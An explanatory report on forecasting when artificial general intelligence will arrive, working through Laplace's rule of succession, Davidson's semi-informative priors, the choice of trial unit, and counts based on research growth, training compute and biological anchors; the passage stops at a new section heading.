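# What counts as an attempt: forecasting the arrival of advanced AI from past failures

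## How a run of failures becomes a forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, and building a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities has been one of its central aims ever since. Forecasters can predict when that will happen by extending trends in what AI systems can do, estimating how much computing a human-like mind would need, or asking experts. They can also set all of that evidence aside and treat the years since 1956, or the research and computing that went into them, as a run of failed attempts. They then use the length of the run to estimate how likely the next attempts are to succeed.

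Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed this method at length for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort was going into AI research and that AGI did not yet exist. His central estimate was that in 2021 this person should have given AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, though other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%. He offered the 8% figure as a starting point that more detailed evidence about AI could move up or down.

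In the rest of this report, an attempt is a real effort, or part of one, that might have produced AGI. A trial is the unit of counting in a forecasting model, such as one calendar year, and it either succeeds or fails.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The arithmetic goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. The plain success rate is a poor guide because it is already 100% after three mornings. For something that has never happened, such as the arrival of AGI, the rate stays at zero.

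Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before any trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call the second assumption a uniform prior. A prior is the spread of belief a person holds before seeing the evidence.

Now suppose that n trials produce s successes. For any given p, the probability of that exact record is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, so by Bayes' theorem each value of p now deserves a weight in proportion to that quantity. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under the new weights:

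∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The answer, known as the rule of succession, follows from the standard result that ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp = a! b!/(a + b + 1)!.

A picture gives the same result without calculus. A point lands at random on a line from 0 to 1, and its position is p. Each trial adds another random point, which counts as a success if it lands to the left of the first. After n trials there are n + 1 points on the line, and the next one is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the left-to-right order. If s points lie to the left of the first, s + 1 of those places mean success, so the probability of success is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

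Laplace's formula gives the same result as starting with one success and one failure, adding the real trials, and taking the overall success rate. Davidson calls the two imaginary starting results virtual observations.

Laplace put recorded history at 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again. He was widely ridiculed for this, but as Zabell pointed out in *The Rule of Succession* (1989), a history of the formula, critics tend to omit that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably better for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The calculation covers only what follows from repetition. Davidson's isolated forecaster also relies on repetition, knowing the length of the record but almost nothing about its causes.

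### Sixty-four years without AGI

If each calendar year counts as one trial, starting after the Dartmouth workshop, there had been 64 trials and no success by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a chance of success in 2021 of (0 + 1)/(64 + 2) = 1/66, or about 1.5%.

To reach 2036 the forecaster needs sixteen more trials. The chance that the first of them fails is 65/66. If it does, the record stands at 65 failures, and the chance that the second fails is 66/67. The chance that all sixteen fail is therefore

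65/66 × 66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves 1 − 65/81 = 16/81, or roughly 20%, for AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson restated the rule in a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. If an event has not happened in n years, the rule gives an even chance that it will take at least another n + 1 years. Applied to AGI at the end of 2020, this meant an even chance of arrival by 2085.

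### In what sense the trials are independent

The trials are independent, like successive throws of a die, only for someone who knows p. Multiplying sixteen probabilities together does not assume that independence. If a forecaster knew that the chance of AGI was exactly 1/66 in every year, sixty-four failures would not change the forecast. The chance for the next year would still be 1/66, and the chance over sixteen years would be 1 − (65/66)¹⁶, or 21.7%.

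Laplace's forecaster does not know p and learns about it from the record. Each failure makes high values of p a little less believable, so the chance of success in the next year falls from 1/66 to 1/67 to 1/68, and the sixteen-year total is 19.8%. The forecaster learns much faster at the beginning. Under a uniform prior, the first trial fails with probability 1/2. The first two both fail with probability 1/3, rather than the 1/4 for two tosses of a fair coin, because the first failure raises the expected chance of another from 1/2 to 2/3.

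Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a lay guide to Davidson's work, explains that p stays constant in the model, while the 1/66 is a belief about p that changes.

The forecaster only has to judge the trials exchangeable, meaning that any given set of successes and failures is equally probable in any order, and need not take the constant p literally. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that anyone who judges an endless series of trials exchangeable must reason exactly as if the trials had an unknown success rate, with a prior over its possible values. Zabell thinks this answers the old complaint against Laplace that nature is not an urn from which people draw balls, because observations resemble draws from an urn to the extent that somebody judges them exchangeable.

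A constant chance of success per trial is a strong assumption for AI. It makes a failed year in the 1950s as informative as one in the 2010s, although later researchers built on earlier work. Davidson lists this assumption among his framework's weaknesses. He also compared the framework with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence before AGI is possible. That model gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of two. The agreement depends on the forecaster having no idea how many steps remain, and so allowing that there could be only one.

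### The general rule

Exchangeability says nothing about which prior to use, and the uniform one is hard to defend for AGI, since it puts the chance of success in the very first year of research at 50%. Davidson therefore let the virtual observations vary. In place of Laplace's one success and one failure, the forecaster starts with v virtual successes and w virtual failures, neither of which has to be a whole number. (In statistical terms, a beta distribution replaces the uniform one.)

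The chance of success on the first trial, before any real failure, is then v/(v + w). Davidson calls this the first-trial probability and writes it as 1/N. Each real failure adds one to the denominator, so after n failures the chance on the next trial is v/(v + w + n). Since v + w equals vN, this simplifies to

chance on the next trial = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1.

When v = 1, the chance over several trials is just as simple. The next trial fails with probability (N − 1 + n)/(N + n), the one after that with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. The same cancellation as before leaves

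chance of success within m more trials = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

With n = 64, m = 16 and Laplace's N = 2, the formula gives 16/81, or 19.8%. Davidson's central choice in 2021 was a first-trial probability of 1/300, which he based on the record of other ambitious projects. Setting N = 300 lowers the result to 16/379, or 4.2%.

Changing the prior cut the forecast from 20% to 4%, though both calculations used the same 64 failures. Those failures lower Laplace's annual chance from 1/2 to 1/66, but Davidson's only from 1/300 to 1/364, a drop of less than a fifth. Someone who expected a very long search learns little from 64 years of failure. A forecaster with v = 1 who began almost certain of immediate success would now be at 16/80, so 20% is the highest forecast that v = 1 can give after this record.

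When v = 1, initial doubt and observed failures are also interchangeable, because N and n enter the formula only as a sum. A forecaster who began at 1/10 and saw ten failures has the same beliefs as one who began at 1/20 and has seen none.

Whatever N and v are, the rule implies that AGI will eventually arrive if the trials continue forever, because the prior gives no weight to p being exactly zero. Davidson therefore set aside some probability for AGI being impossible. If that probability starts at 20%, 64 failures raise it to 23%, and the 4.2% falls to 3.2%.

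### How strongly the forecast resists failure

The more virtual successes (v) a forecaster assumes, the less a given run of failures lowers the forecast. If the annual chance starts at 1/100 and fifty years pass without success, it falls to 1/600 with v = 0.1, to 1/150 with v = 1, and only to 1/105 with v = 10. The last column of the table, which uses Davidson's figures, gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 after the 64 failures up to 2020.

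| Virtual successes | Annual chance after 50 failures | Annual chance after 100 failures | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 | 14% |

A low v suits someone who thinks AGI must be either fairly easy or extremely hard. Fifty failures nearly rule out "fairly easy", so the estimate of p falls sharply. Someone who has seen many closely similar projects and is confident about how hard this one is would choose a high v. In the limit of very large v, failures don't change the estimate, because the forecaster treats p as known.

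Davidson thought neither extreme fitted AGI. If the annual chance is 1/100, fifty failures in a row are unremarkable, so a fall to 1/600 is too much. A hundred failures in a row would happen only about 37% of the time, so they ought to lower the estimate below 1/110. He preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. This is a judgement about which updates look sensible, and he expected readers to differ somewhat. At his central first-trial probability the choice makes little difference, since v = 0.5 gives a 3.6% chance of AGI by 2036 and v = 1 gives 4.2%.

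The value 1 also has a practical advantage. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success reaches one half after N − 1 trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is therefore equivalent to saying in 1956 that AGI was as likely as not to take more than 299 years. People can argue about that claim more easily than about the shape of a prior.

### Four choices

These formulas take four inputs. The first-trial probability and the number of virtual successes together set the forecaster's beliefs before the first failure. The start date is the date from which failures count. Davidson mostly used 1956, but he also tested other dates. The trial definition sets what counts as one trial, which can be a calendar year, as in every calculation so far, or a given percentage increase in the research done to date or in the computing used to train AI systems.

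The last two inputs determine n, the number of past failures. The trial definition also determines m, the number of trials left before the forecast date. Sixteen years always contain sixteen calendar-year trials, but if a trial is a rise in research, m depends on how quickly research grows, which must itself be forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the field grew so fast that the sixteen years to 2036 contained as many trials as the 64 years before them. With N still at 300 and n at 64, m would also be 64, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 64/427, or 15%, compared with 4.2% when each trial is a calendar year.

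The mathematics doesn't determine which of those two figures to use, because n and m are both counts and someone has to choose the unit. Two laboratories that pursue the same idea on the same hardware might count as one failure or two, and a year with ten thousand researchers might count the same as a year with ten, or much more.

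## Counting years of effort

The simplest definition of a trial is one year of serious work on AGI. Anyone can check how many such years have passed, whereas totals of researchers or computing have to come from patchy records. Counting years also requires no theory of how research turns into results. Someone who counts researchers must decide whether doubling their number doubles progress, and most economists who study innovation think it does not.

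Counting years gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. This can be reasonable if what matters is the percentage growth in the total work done so far. If that total doubles every ten years, the 1960s and the 2010s each contain one doubling, even though far more people worked in the 2010s. Davidson noted that the scientific workforce has grown exponentially in many areas since about 1950, while productivity has not grown at a faster percentage rate. The past projects that forecasters compare with AGI mostly belonged to growing fields too, so a starting chance based on how many years they took already allows for ordinary growth. Counting years becomes less reliable if AI research grows much faster or slower than those fields did, which is why Davidson also counted research and computing.

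### The choice of unit

Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long the trial is. The chance that the first k trials all fail is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1)

Ten years contain five two-year trials, ten one-year trials or 120 one-month trials. Under the rule, the chance of AGI within ten years of the Dartmouth workshop is therefore 5/6, 10/11 or 120/121, depending on the unit. Davidson gave these figures as 83%, 91% and 99%, and considered the spread a serious fault in the rule because nothing about AI makes one unit a better choice than another.

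In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) traced the fault to the prior with an example about earthquakes. Two seismologists have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake, and want to know the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other treats it as ten trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree despite having the same data because, before any observation, the first gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11.

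A long record makes most of this disagreement disappear. The table applies Laplace's rule to AGI with four units.

| Length of one trial | AGI within the first ten years | AGI in 2021–2036, after 64 years without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99.2% | 20.0% |
| One day | 99.97% | 20.0% |

If each month counts as a trial, there had been 768 failures by the end of 2020, and 192 more trials remained before the end of 2036. The chance of at least one success in those trials was 192/961, almost the same as the 16/81 from counting years. Davidson's rule of thumb is that the choice of unit makes a negligible difference once there are more than five trials on each side of the present.

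The agreement holds only for someone who is sure that AGI is possible. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 64 years without AGI was 1/65 if trials are years and 1/769 if they are months. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace. Such a long failure is much more likely if AGI is impossible, so the forecaster's 20% rises to 94% with yearly trials and 99.5% with monthly ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 1.1% with yearly trials and 0.1% with monthly ones, so the choice of unit matters again.

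### Fixing the chance over a span of years

Davidson fixes this by choosing the trial and the first-trial probability together. The forecaster first decides how likely success was over some span, such as 10% in the first twenty years, then derives the first-trial probability from it. With one virtual success, this example gives a first-trial probability of 1/181 if trials are years and 1/2,161 if they are months. The monthly version has twelve times as many trials, but its first-trial probability is about a twelfth as large, so both versions give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

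The reason is easiest to see in a formula that uses years throughout. Let h be the number of years within which the forecaster originally gave AGI an even chance. With one virtual success, h is the length of N − 1 trials, and the earlier formula becomes

chance of AGI within m more years = m/(h + n + m)

where n is the number of years already spent. Every term is now a length of time. Measuring in months multiplies the top and bottom by twelve and leaves the answer alone. Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300 per year corresponds to h = 299 years. Laplace's rule sets h equal to one trial, so whoever shortens the trial also makes the forecaster more optimistic. (With other numbers of virtual successes, small differences between units remain, but they vanish as the trials get shorter. Davidson used very short trials in his calculations for this reason.)

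### The time-invariant rule

Sevilla and Erdil wanted a rule that forecasters could use without first choosing h. They replaced separate trials with a process that can succeed at any moment, at an unknown average rate of λ successes per year. For a given λ, the chance of no success in m years is e^(−λm).

They then looked for a prior over λ that is the same in every unit of time. If f(λ) is the density of the prior, a change of unit by a factor c turns it into c·f(cλ). The two must be equal for every c, and this is true only if f(λ) is proportional to 1/λ. Updating that prior on S successes in n years gives

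chance of no success in the next m years = (n/(n + m))ˢ

For example, Chile had three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in the about twelve years between early 2010 and 2022. The first only marks the start of the period, so S is 2. The chance of no such earthquake in the following 7.5 years is therefore (12/19.5)², or 38%.

For AGI, S is zero, so the formula gives a 100% chance of no success however long people wait. Sevilla and Erdil called this absurd. It happens because the prior 1/λ puts unlimited weight on rates close to zero, and only a success can remove that weight.

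For events that have never happened they therefore used another method, which they credited to Eric Neyman. Divide each year into k equal trials and apply Laplace's rule. After nk failures, the chance that the next mk trials also fail is

(nk + 1)/(nk + mk + 1)

As k grows, the two 1s stop mattering and the fraction approaches n/(n + m). The chance of success within m more years is then m/(n + m). For AGI at the end of 2020, this was 16/80, or 20%. Sevilla and Erdil reached the same formula from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that favours hypotheses a short computer program can express.

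Both routes in effect add one virtual success, and much of the 20% comes from that addition. Adding v virtual successes gives 1 − (n/(n + m))ᵛ, which also doesn't depend on the unit. With v = 0.5, the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 10.6%, and as v approaches zero, so does the chance. Requiring the same answer in every unit therefore does not determine the forecast.

The time-invariant rule is also the case h = 0 in the formula above, which means the forecaster began by expecting success at once. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledged that the rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still too short to outweigh that expectation. They recommended methods like Davidson's for such cases. AGI in 2020 was such a case for anyone who had expected the search to take centuries.

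### Elapsed time as the only evidence

The formula m/(n + m) can also be derived without trials. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) takes the astronomers' assumption that observers do not occupy a special place and applies it to time. If a person observes something at a random moment in its existence, the share of its lifetime already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will last more than m further years only if that share is below n/(n + m).

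Gott's argument can be applied here to the period of AI research without AGI, which was 64 years old at the end of 2020. It gives a 20% chance that this period would end within the next sixteen years. His 95% range for the remaining time runs from 1/39 to 39 times the period's present age, or from about twenty months to 2,496 years.

In *Space Longevity*, Gott reported a test on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. The 95% ranges had proved right for 94.55% of them, with one case undecided. This is good evidence that the ranges work on average across a large group observed on an arbitrary date, but weaker evidence about a single case whose age the forecaster knows. Nobody would give a ninety-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, because people know how long human lives usually last. *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) makes this objection,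 arguing that the assumption of a random moment does not by itself justify a prediction from a known age, and that the two usual derivations of Gott's rule are flawed. A forecaster who applies the rule to AGI still needs some belief about how long such searches tend to take.

Gott's formula describes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond a given time falls as a fixed power of that time. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, showed how Laplace's assumptions lead to this distribution. If something has a constant but unknown chance of ending each year, and every value of that chance up to some maximum is initially equally likely, the probability that it survives to time t eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. The longer it has lasted, the longer an observer should expect it to continue, even if it has not become more durable.

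Fallenstein and Mennen's *Predicting AGI* (2013) brought the Pareto distribution to AI forecasting and used Laplace's rule as one argument for it. They used the distribution to forecast when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains before AGI, a point they compared to a plane starting to taxi towards the runway. Davidson discussed the same distribution as a forecast of AGI itself. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), an announcement from the research institute where Fallenstein was an associate, reports their conclusion that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a normal distribution with the same median. In Gott's version, after 64 years of failure, the median wait is another 64 years, but the wait has a one-in-five chance of ending within 16.

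Pareto distributions are scale-invariant, so the chance of success before the elapsed time doubles is the same no matter how long the effort has already failed. In Gott's version, this chance is 50%. After one year of failure, there is an even chance of success in the second year, and after thirty years, an even chance of success in the next thirty.

Davidson objected that these two chances should be very different. People who had worked on AGI for one year already had good reason to think it would be hard, apart from that year's failure. With his central first-trial probability, the chance in year two is 1/301, or 0.3%, and the chance in the thirty years after thirty years of failure is 30/359, or 8.4%. He accepted scale invariance as an approximation for the distant future, however. If AGI takes far longer than anyone first expected, the length of the failure becomes the main reason for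 doubt, and n outweighs h in the formula.

### The chance in the first year

Laplace's 50% for the first year is open to the same objection. Davidson argued that highly ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and that people could have known this in 1956. The uniform prior leaves that knowledge out and treats AGI arriving or not arriving in the first year as equally likely, as if nothing were known about either outcome. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for expressing ignorance, also starts at 50%, and it implies an 82% chance of AGI within the first ten years.

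The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop hoped that ten people could make a significant advance on some of the problems of machine intelligence in two months. Their optimism is a reason to start with a somewhat higher probability, but such an advance would fall far short of software that can do virtually any cognitive task.

Sixty-four failures only partly correct a starting chance that is too high, so Laplace's rule still gave a forecast of 20% for 2036, compared with Davidson's central forecast of 4.2%. Davidson preferred first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100 per year. The table shows what they implied in 2021, assuming one virtual success and a start date of 1956.

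| Chance in the first year | Years to an even chance, as seen in 1956 | AGI by 2036, ignoring the 64 failures | AGI by 2036, counting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 15% | 8.9% |

The failures barely change the forecast in the first row but cut it by about two-fifths in the last. Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI so far was not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. He also concluded that a forecast below about 5% had to rest mainly on a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

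### When a change of trial matters

Davidson called a change in what counts as a trial trivial if it divides the same quantity into larger or smaller pieces. Such a change doesn't affect the ratio of future to past trials. For example, 16 years are a quarter of 64 years, just as 192 months are a quarter of 768 months. The forecast stays the same as long as the forecaster rescales the starting odds to match.

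The ratio of future to past trying depends on how trying is measured. Ord considered cases in which the yearly chance of success grows as a power of the time elapsed. Suppose it grows in direct proportion, so that success is twice as likely in year sixty as in year thirty. The amount of trying up to year t then grows as t². By the end of 2020 it was 64², or 4,096 units, and the years to 2036 would add 80² − 64², or 2,304 units. That addition is 56% of the past total, compared with 25% in a plain count of years. Under the time-invariant rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 20% to 2,304/6,400, or 36%.

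Rescaling the starting odds can't undo this change, because no fixed number of the new units makes up a year. Rescaling can even reverse the direction of the effect. If the forecaster keeps Davidson's central belief that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years, h in the new units is 299², or 89,401. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 2,304/95,801, or 2.4%, compared with 4.2% when every year counts the same. If later years are more promising but the even-chance date stays the same, more of the probability has to fall near that date and less in the early decades, including the sixteen years to 2036.

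## Counting growth in research and computing

Researchers make attempts by trying ideas and training systems, so a year with ten times as many people or machines should include more attempts. A forecaster who takes this view counts research inputs instead of years, and must decide how quickly the returns to extra inputs diminish.

### Three ways to count researchers

Davidson compared three definitions of a research trial. In the first, each researcher-year is a trial. In the second, the number of trials in a year is the number of 1% increases it takes to get from one researcher to the number working that year. A year with 10,000 researchers therefore has twice as many trials as a year with 100, because going from 100 to 10,000 takes as many 1% increases as going from 1 to 100. In the third, a trial occurs each time the total number of researcher-years since the field began grows by 1%.

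| One trial | Diminishing returns to research | Trials per year in a field that grows at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | None | Grow exponentially |
| 1% more researchers within a year | Within each year, but not from year to year | Rise in a straight line |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | Within each year and from year to year | Stay constant |

Counting each researcher-year as an attempt gives odd results in a growing field. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2056, used one virtual success and expected research to grow by 11% a year. Let h be the total research done by 2056. The chance that AGI arrives before the total reaches R is then R/(h + R), which is 25% when R is a third of h and 75% when R is three times h. At 11% growth, the total goes from a third of h to three times h in only 21 years, so half the probability falls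 in those 21 years around 2056. The first thirty years of the field get less than 0.1%. Davidson thought nobody in 1956 knew enough about the difficulty of AGI to be so specific about its date.

Further failure also eventually stops lowering the forecast. Once R is far larger than h, each new year adds 11% to all past research, and the chance of success in that year is 0.11/1.11, or about 10%. Each year of failure lowers the estimated chance of success per researcher-year, but the number of researcher-years grows just fast enough to compensate. Even after a thousand years of failure, the forecaster would still give about a 10% chance of success in the next year.

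The second definition avoids both results. It resembles Ord's case in which the yearly chance of success rises in proportion to the time elapsed. Davidson found its forecasts plausible but could not connect it in any simple way to what economists know about research. He preferred the third definition, which has such a connection.

### Why a 1% rise in total research

The connection runs through a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

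dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Past discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is positive, while ideas get harder to find as the field advances if φ is negative.

Jones argued that φ must be less than 1. If φ were exactly 1, the percentage growth rate of technology would be δL, and doubling the number of researchers would double that rate. But the number of researchers has grown without any such acceleration.

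To see what the model implies for total research, divide both sides by A^φ and add up over time. The right-hand side becomes δR, where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. The left-hand side becomes A^(1−φ)/(1 − φ), so

A = kRᵐ, with m = 1/(1 − φ)

where k is another constant. Technology is a power of cumulative research. A 1% rise in R multiplies A by 1.01ᵐ, however much research came before. If φ is 0.5, then m is 2 and each 1% of research brings 2.01% of progress. If φ is −1, it brings about 0.5%. The forecaster doesn't need to know which is right, because m is the same for every trial and the first-trial probability absorbs it.

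(The derivation needs some research to exist before the count begins, since the first researcher-year would otherwise be an infinite percentage rise. Davidson assumed that the field was already growing steadily in 1956.)

Jones's model relates research to the level of technology, A, but doesn't specify what level AGI would require. Davidson therefore added the assumption that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He chose this assumption because he was unsure of the required level by several orders of magnitude, and because he thought that successive 1% rises involve similar amounts of progress in quality.

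An alternative is to give each absolute increase in A the same chance of producing AGI. If φ is zero, technology is proportional to research, so this is the same as counting single researcher-years. Davidson objected that each successive 1% of progress would then be more likely to produce AGI than the last, whereas impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent in that way.

Davidson's assumption of equal chances per percentage step has weaknesses too. Economists can measure A through productivity, but AI in 1956 had no comparable scale, and steps that are equal percentages on one scale may be unequal on another. The assumption also suits only a forecaster with no idea how far away AGI is, since anyone with evidence about the distance should give some steps more weight than others. Davidson noted that people tend to join a field because it is making progress, which is evidence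 that all three counts leave out.

### Carrying the starting odds across

Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300 is for a trial of one calendar year. To count each 1% rise in research as a trial instead, he chose a new probability that gives the same forecast as counting years if AI research grows as fast as research in a typical field.

He set the typical rate at 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States between 1930 and 2014. He used 11% for AI, mainly because the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found in 2019 that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades.

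A total growing at 4.3% rises by 1% about 4.2 times a year, and one growing at 11% does so about 10.5 times. One year of AI research therefore counts as ln 1.11/ln 1.043, or 2.48, years in a typical field. The 64 years to the end of 2020 become 159 typical years, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 become 40. The starting odds still mean an even chance within 299 typical years, so with one virtual success the earlier formula gives

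40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

compared with 4.2% for calendar years. Faster growth multiplies the failures as well as the future trials, but the 299 years of initial doubt stay fixed, so the future trials gain weight against them. While growth is steady, the result still cannot pass the 20% ceiling for calendar years, because there are always four past trials for each future one.

The table shows how far the two growth rates matter, using Davidson's figures for AGI by 2036.

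| Growth of AI research | Typical field grows 4.3% a year | Typical field grows 8.6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 11% | 7.6% |

Neither rate was well known in 2021. Attendance at the largest AI conferences had grown by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018, but data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, showed AI publications growing by only 3% a year over the latest decade. The typical rate of 4.3% describes American research as a whole, where large, slow-growing fields dominate the average, and Davidson acknowledged that smaller fields may grow faster. AI was a very small field in 1956, and a forecaster who compares it with other young fields should lean towards the right-hand column, where most of the increase over the calendar count disappears.

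The number of virtual successes also affects the estimate more than it did for calendar years, because there are more failures to count. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the central estimate from 7.9% to 5.8%.

A recent surge in recruitment changes the forecast less than one might expect. If the field grew by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% afterwards, the number of researchers would start growing faster at once, but the growth of total research to date would catch up slowly. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be 9.7%, the same as if growth had been 16% since 1956, because slower early growth means both fewer past failures and fewer future trials, and these effects offset each other.

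The count also slows if the field stops growing, because with a constant number of researchers, each 1% rise in total research takes longer than the one before. Davidson calculated that if research grew at the typical 4.3% a year until 2100 and then levelled off, a forecaster in 1956 should have given a 56% chance that AGI would take more than 1,200 years, compared with 20% under the calendar count.

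### Counting training compute

Many researchers regard computing power as the main driver of progress in AI, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount of training compute yet used for a single AI system. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. He would have preferred to count all the computing used in AI research, but that total is harder to measure and forecast.

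The justification is similar to the one for research. If the forecaster replaces L in Jones's equation with the rate at which the compute used in the largest training run grows, the level of technology becomes a power of that compute. Each 1% increase in compute then improves technology by a fixed percentage, and the forecaster again assumes that each 1% improvement has the same chance of producing AGI.

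To carry over the starting odds, Davidson defined X as the number of doublings of the largest training run that have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of total research. He estimated X from an OpenAI analysis by Hernandez and Brown (2020) of ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match a leading 2012 system by a factor of 44, which is about 5.5 halvings. At 11% growth, total research doubled roughly once in that time, so one doubling of research was equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computing. He used X = 5 for his central estimate and noted that the true figure could be higher, since researchers also contribute in ways this test doesn't measure.

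Computing can contribute substantially even when X is high, because it has grown so quickly. The training compute of notable models has recently grown about 4.1-fold a year, or about two doublings. With X at 5.5, that equals 0.37 doublings of research a year, more than twice the 0.15 doublings from 11% annual growth in research itself.

Davidson started the count from the computing that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹¹ times as much, and the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost around $4.6 million. Together these make 59 doublings in the computing used. He expected the price of computing to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and he tried two figures for the cost of the largest run by then, a conservative $100 million and an aggressive $100 billion. With the fall in price, these imply 11 and 21 more doublings.

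Dividing the doublings by X converts them into doublings of research. Each doubling of research takes 16.5 years in a typical field, so multiplying by 16.5 gives the equivalent number of typical years. All the counts can then go into the same formula, with 299 typical years as the time to an even chance.

| What the forecaster counts | Typical years of failure by 2020 | Typical years from 2021 to 2036 | AGI by 2036 |
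|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| Total research, growing 11% a year | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| Training compute, $100 million run by 2036 | 193 | 37 | 6.9% |
| Training compute, $100 billion run by 2036 | 193 | 69 | 12% |

Weighting the two spending figures equally gives a forecast of about 9.5%. The result depends heavily on X. At X = 1, the two compute forecasts are 13% and 22%, and at X = 10 they are 4.4% and 8.1%. If X were very large, so that computing hardly mattered, the forecast would fall almost to zero even if research were growing quickly, because under this count all progress comes from computing.

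### Starting odds from biology

Davidson also set the starting odds for compute without using X, by comparing AI training with the computation brains do. His colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person's first thirty years last about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain performs roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Under the lifetime anchor, AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses that much compute.

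The much more demanding evolution anchor gives AGI an even chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP. Another colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated that this was the total computing done by all the nervous systems through which evolution produced humans. Davidson combined this anchor with the idea that developers would need to run a brain-sized system for at least two weeks to debug it, which takes about 10²¹ FLOP, so failures with less computing than that don't count.

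The evolution anchor assumes AGI needs 10¹⁷ times more computing than the lifetime anchor does, yet it gives the higher forecast. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the lifetime figure, so the lifetime anchor implied a nearly even chance of AGI by 2020. Under that anchor, AGI's absence is strong evidence against an early arrival. The evolution anchor covers twenty tenfold increases, from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and only about 2.5 of them had been tried by 2020, without producing AGI. A $100 million training run by 2036 would add 3.3 more, for a chance of 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%.

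A last variant drops the rule of succession. Someone nearly certain that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough can spread 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty tenfold increases and reserve the other 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more. The rule of succession cannot do this, because it always puts more probability on early trials.

| Source of the starting odds | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
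|---|---|---|
| Research count, X = 5 | 6.9% | 12% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Davidson weighted all four methods and both spending figures equally to get his central compute estimate of 15%, though he did not literally believe the biological hypotheses. Most of the rise from 9.5% to 15% comes from the two methods that ignore every failure below 10²¹ FLOP, so the late start date explains more of the rise than any knowledge about brains does.

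### Whether research and computing can be separated

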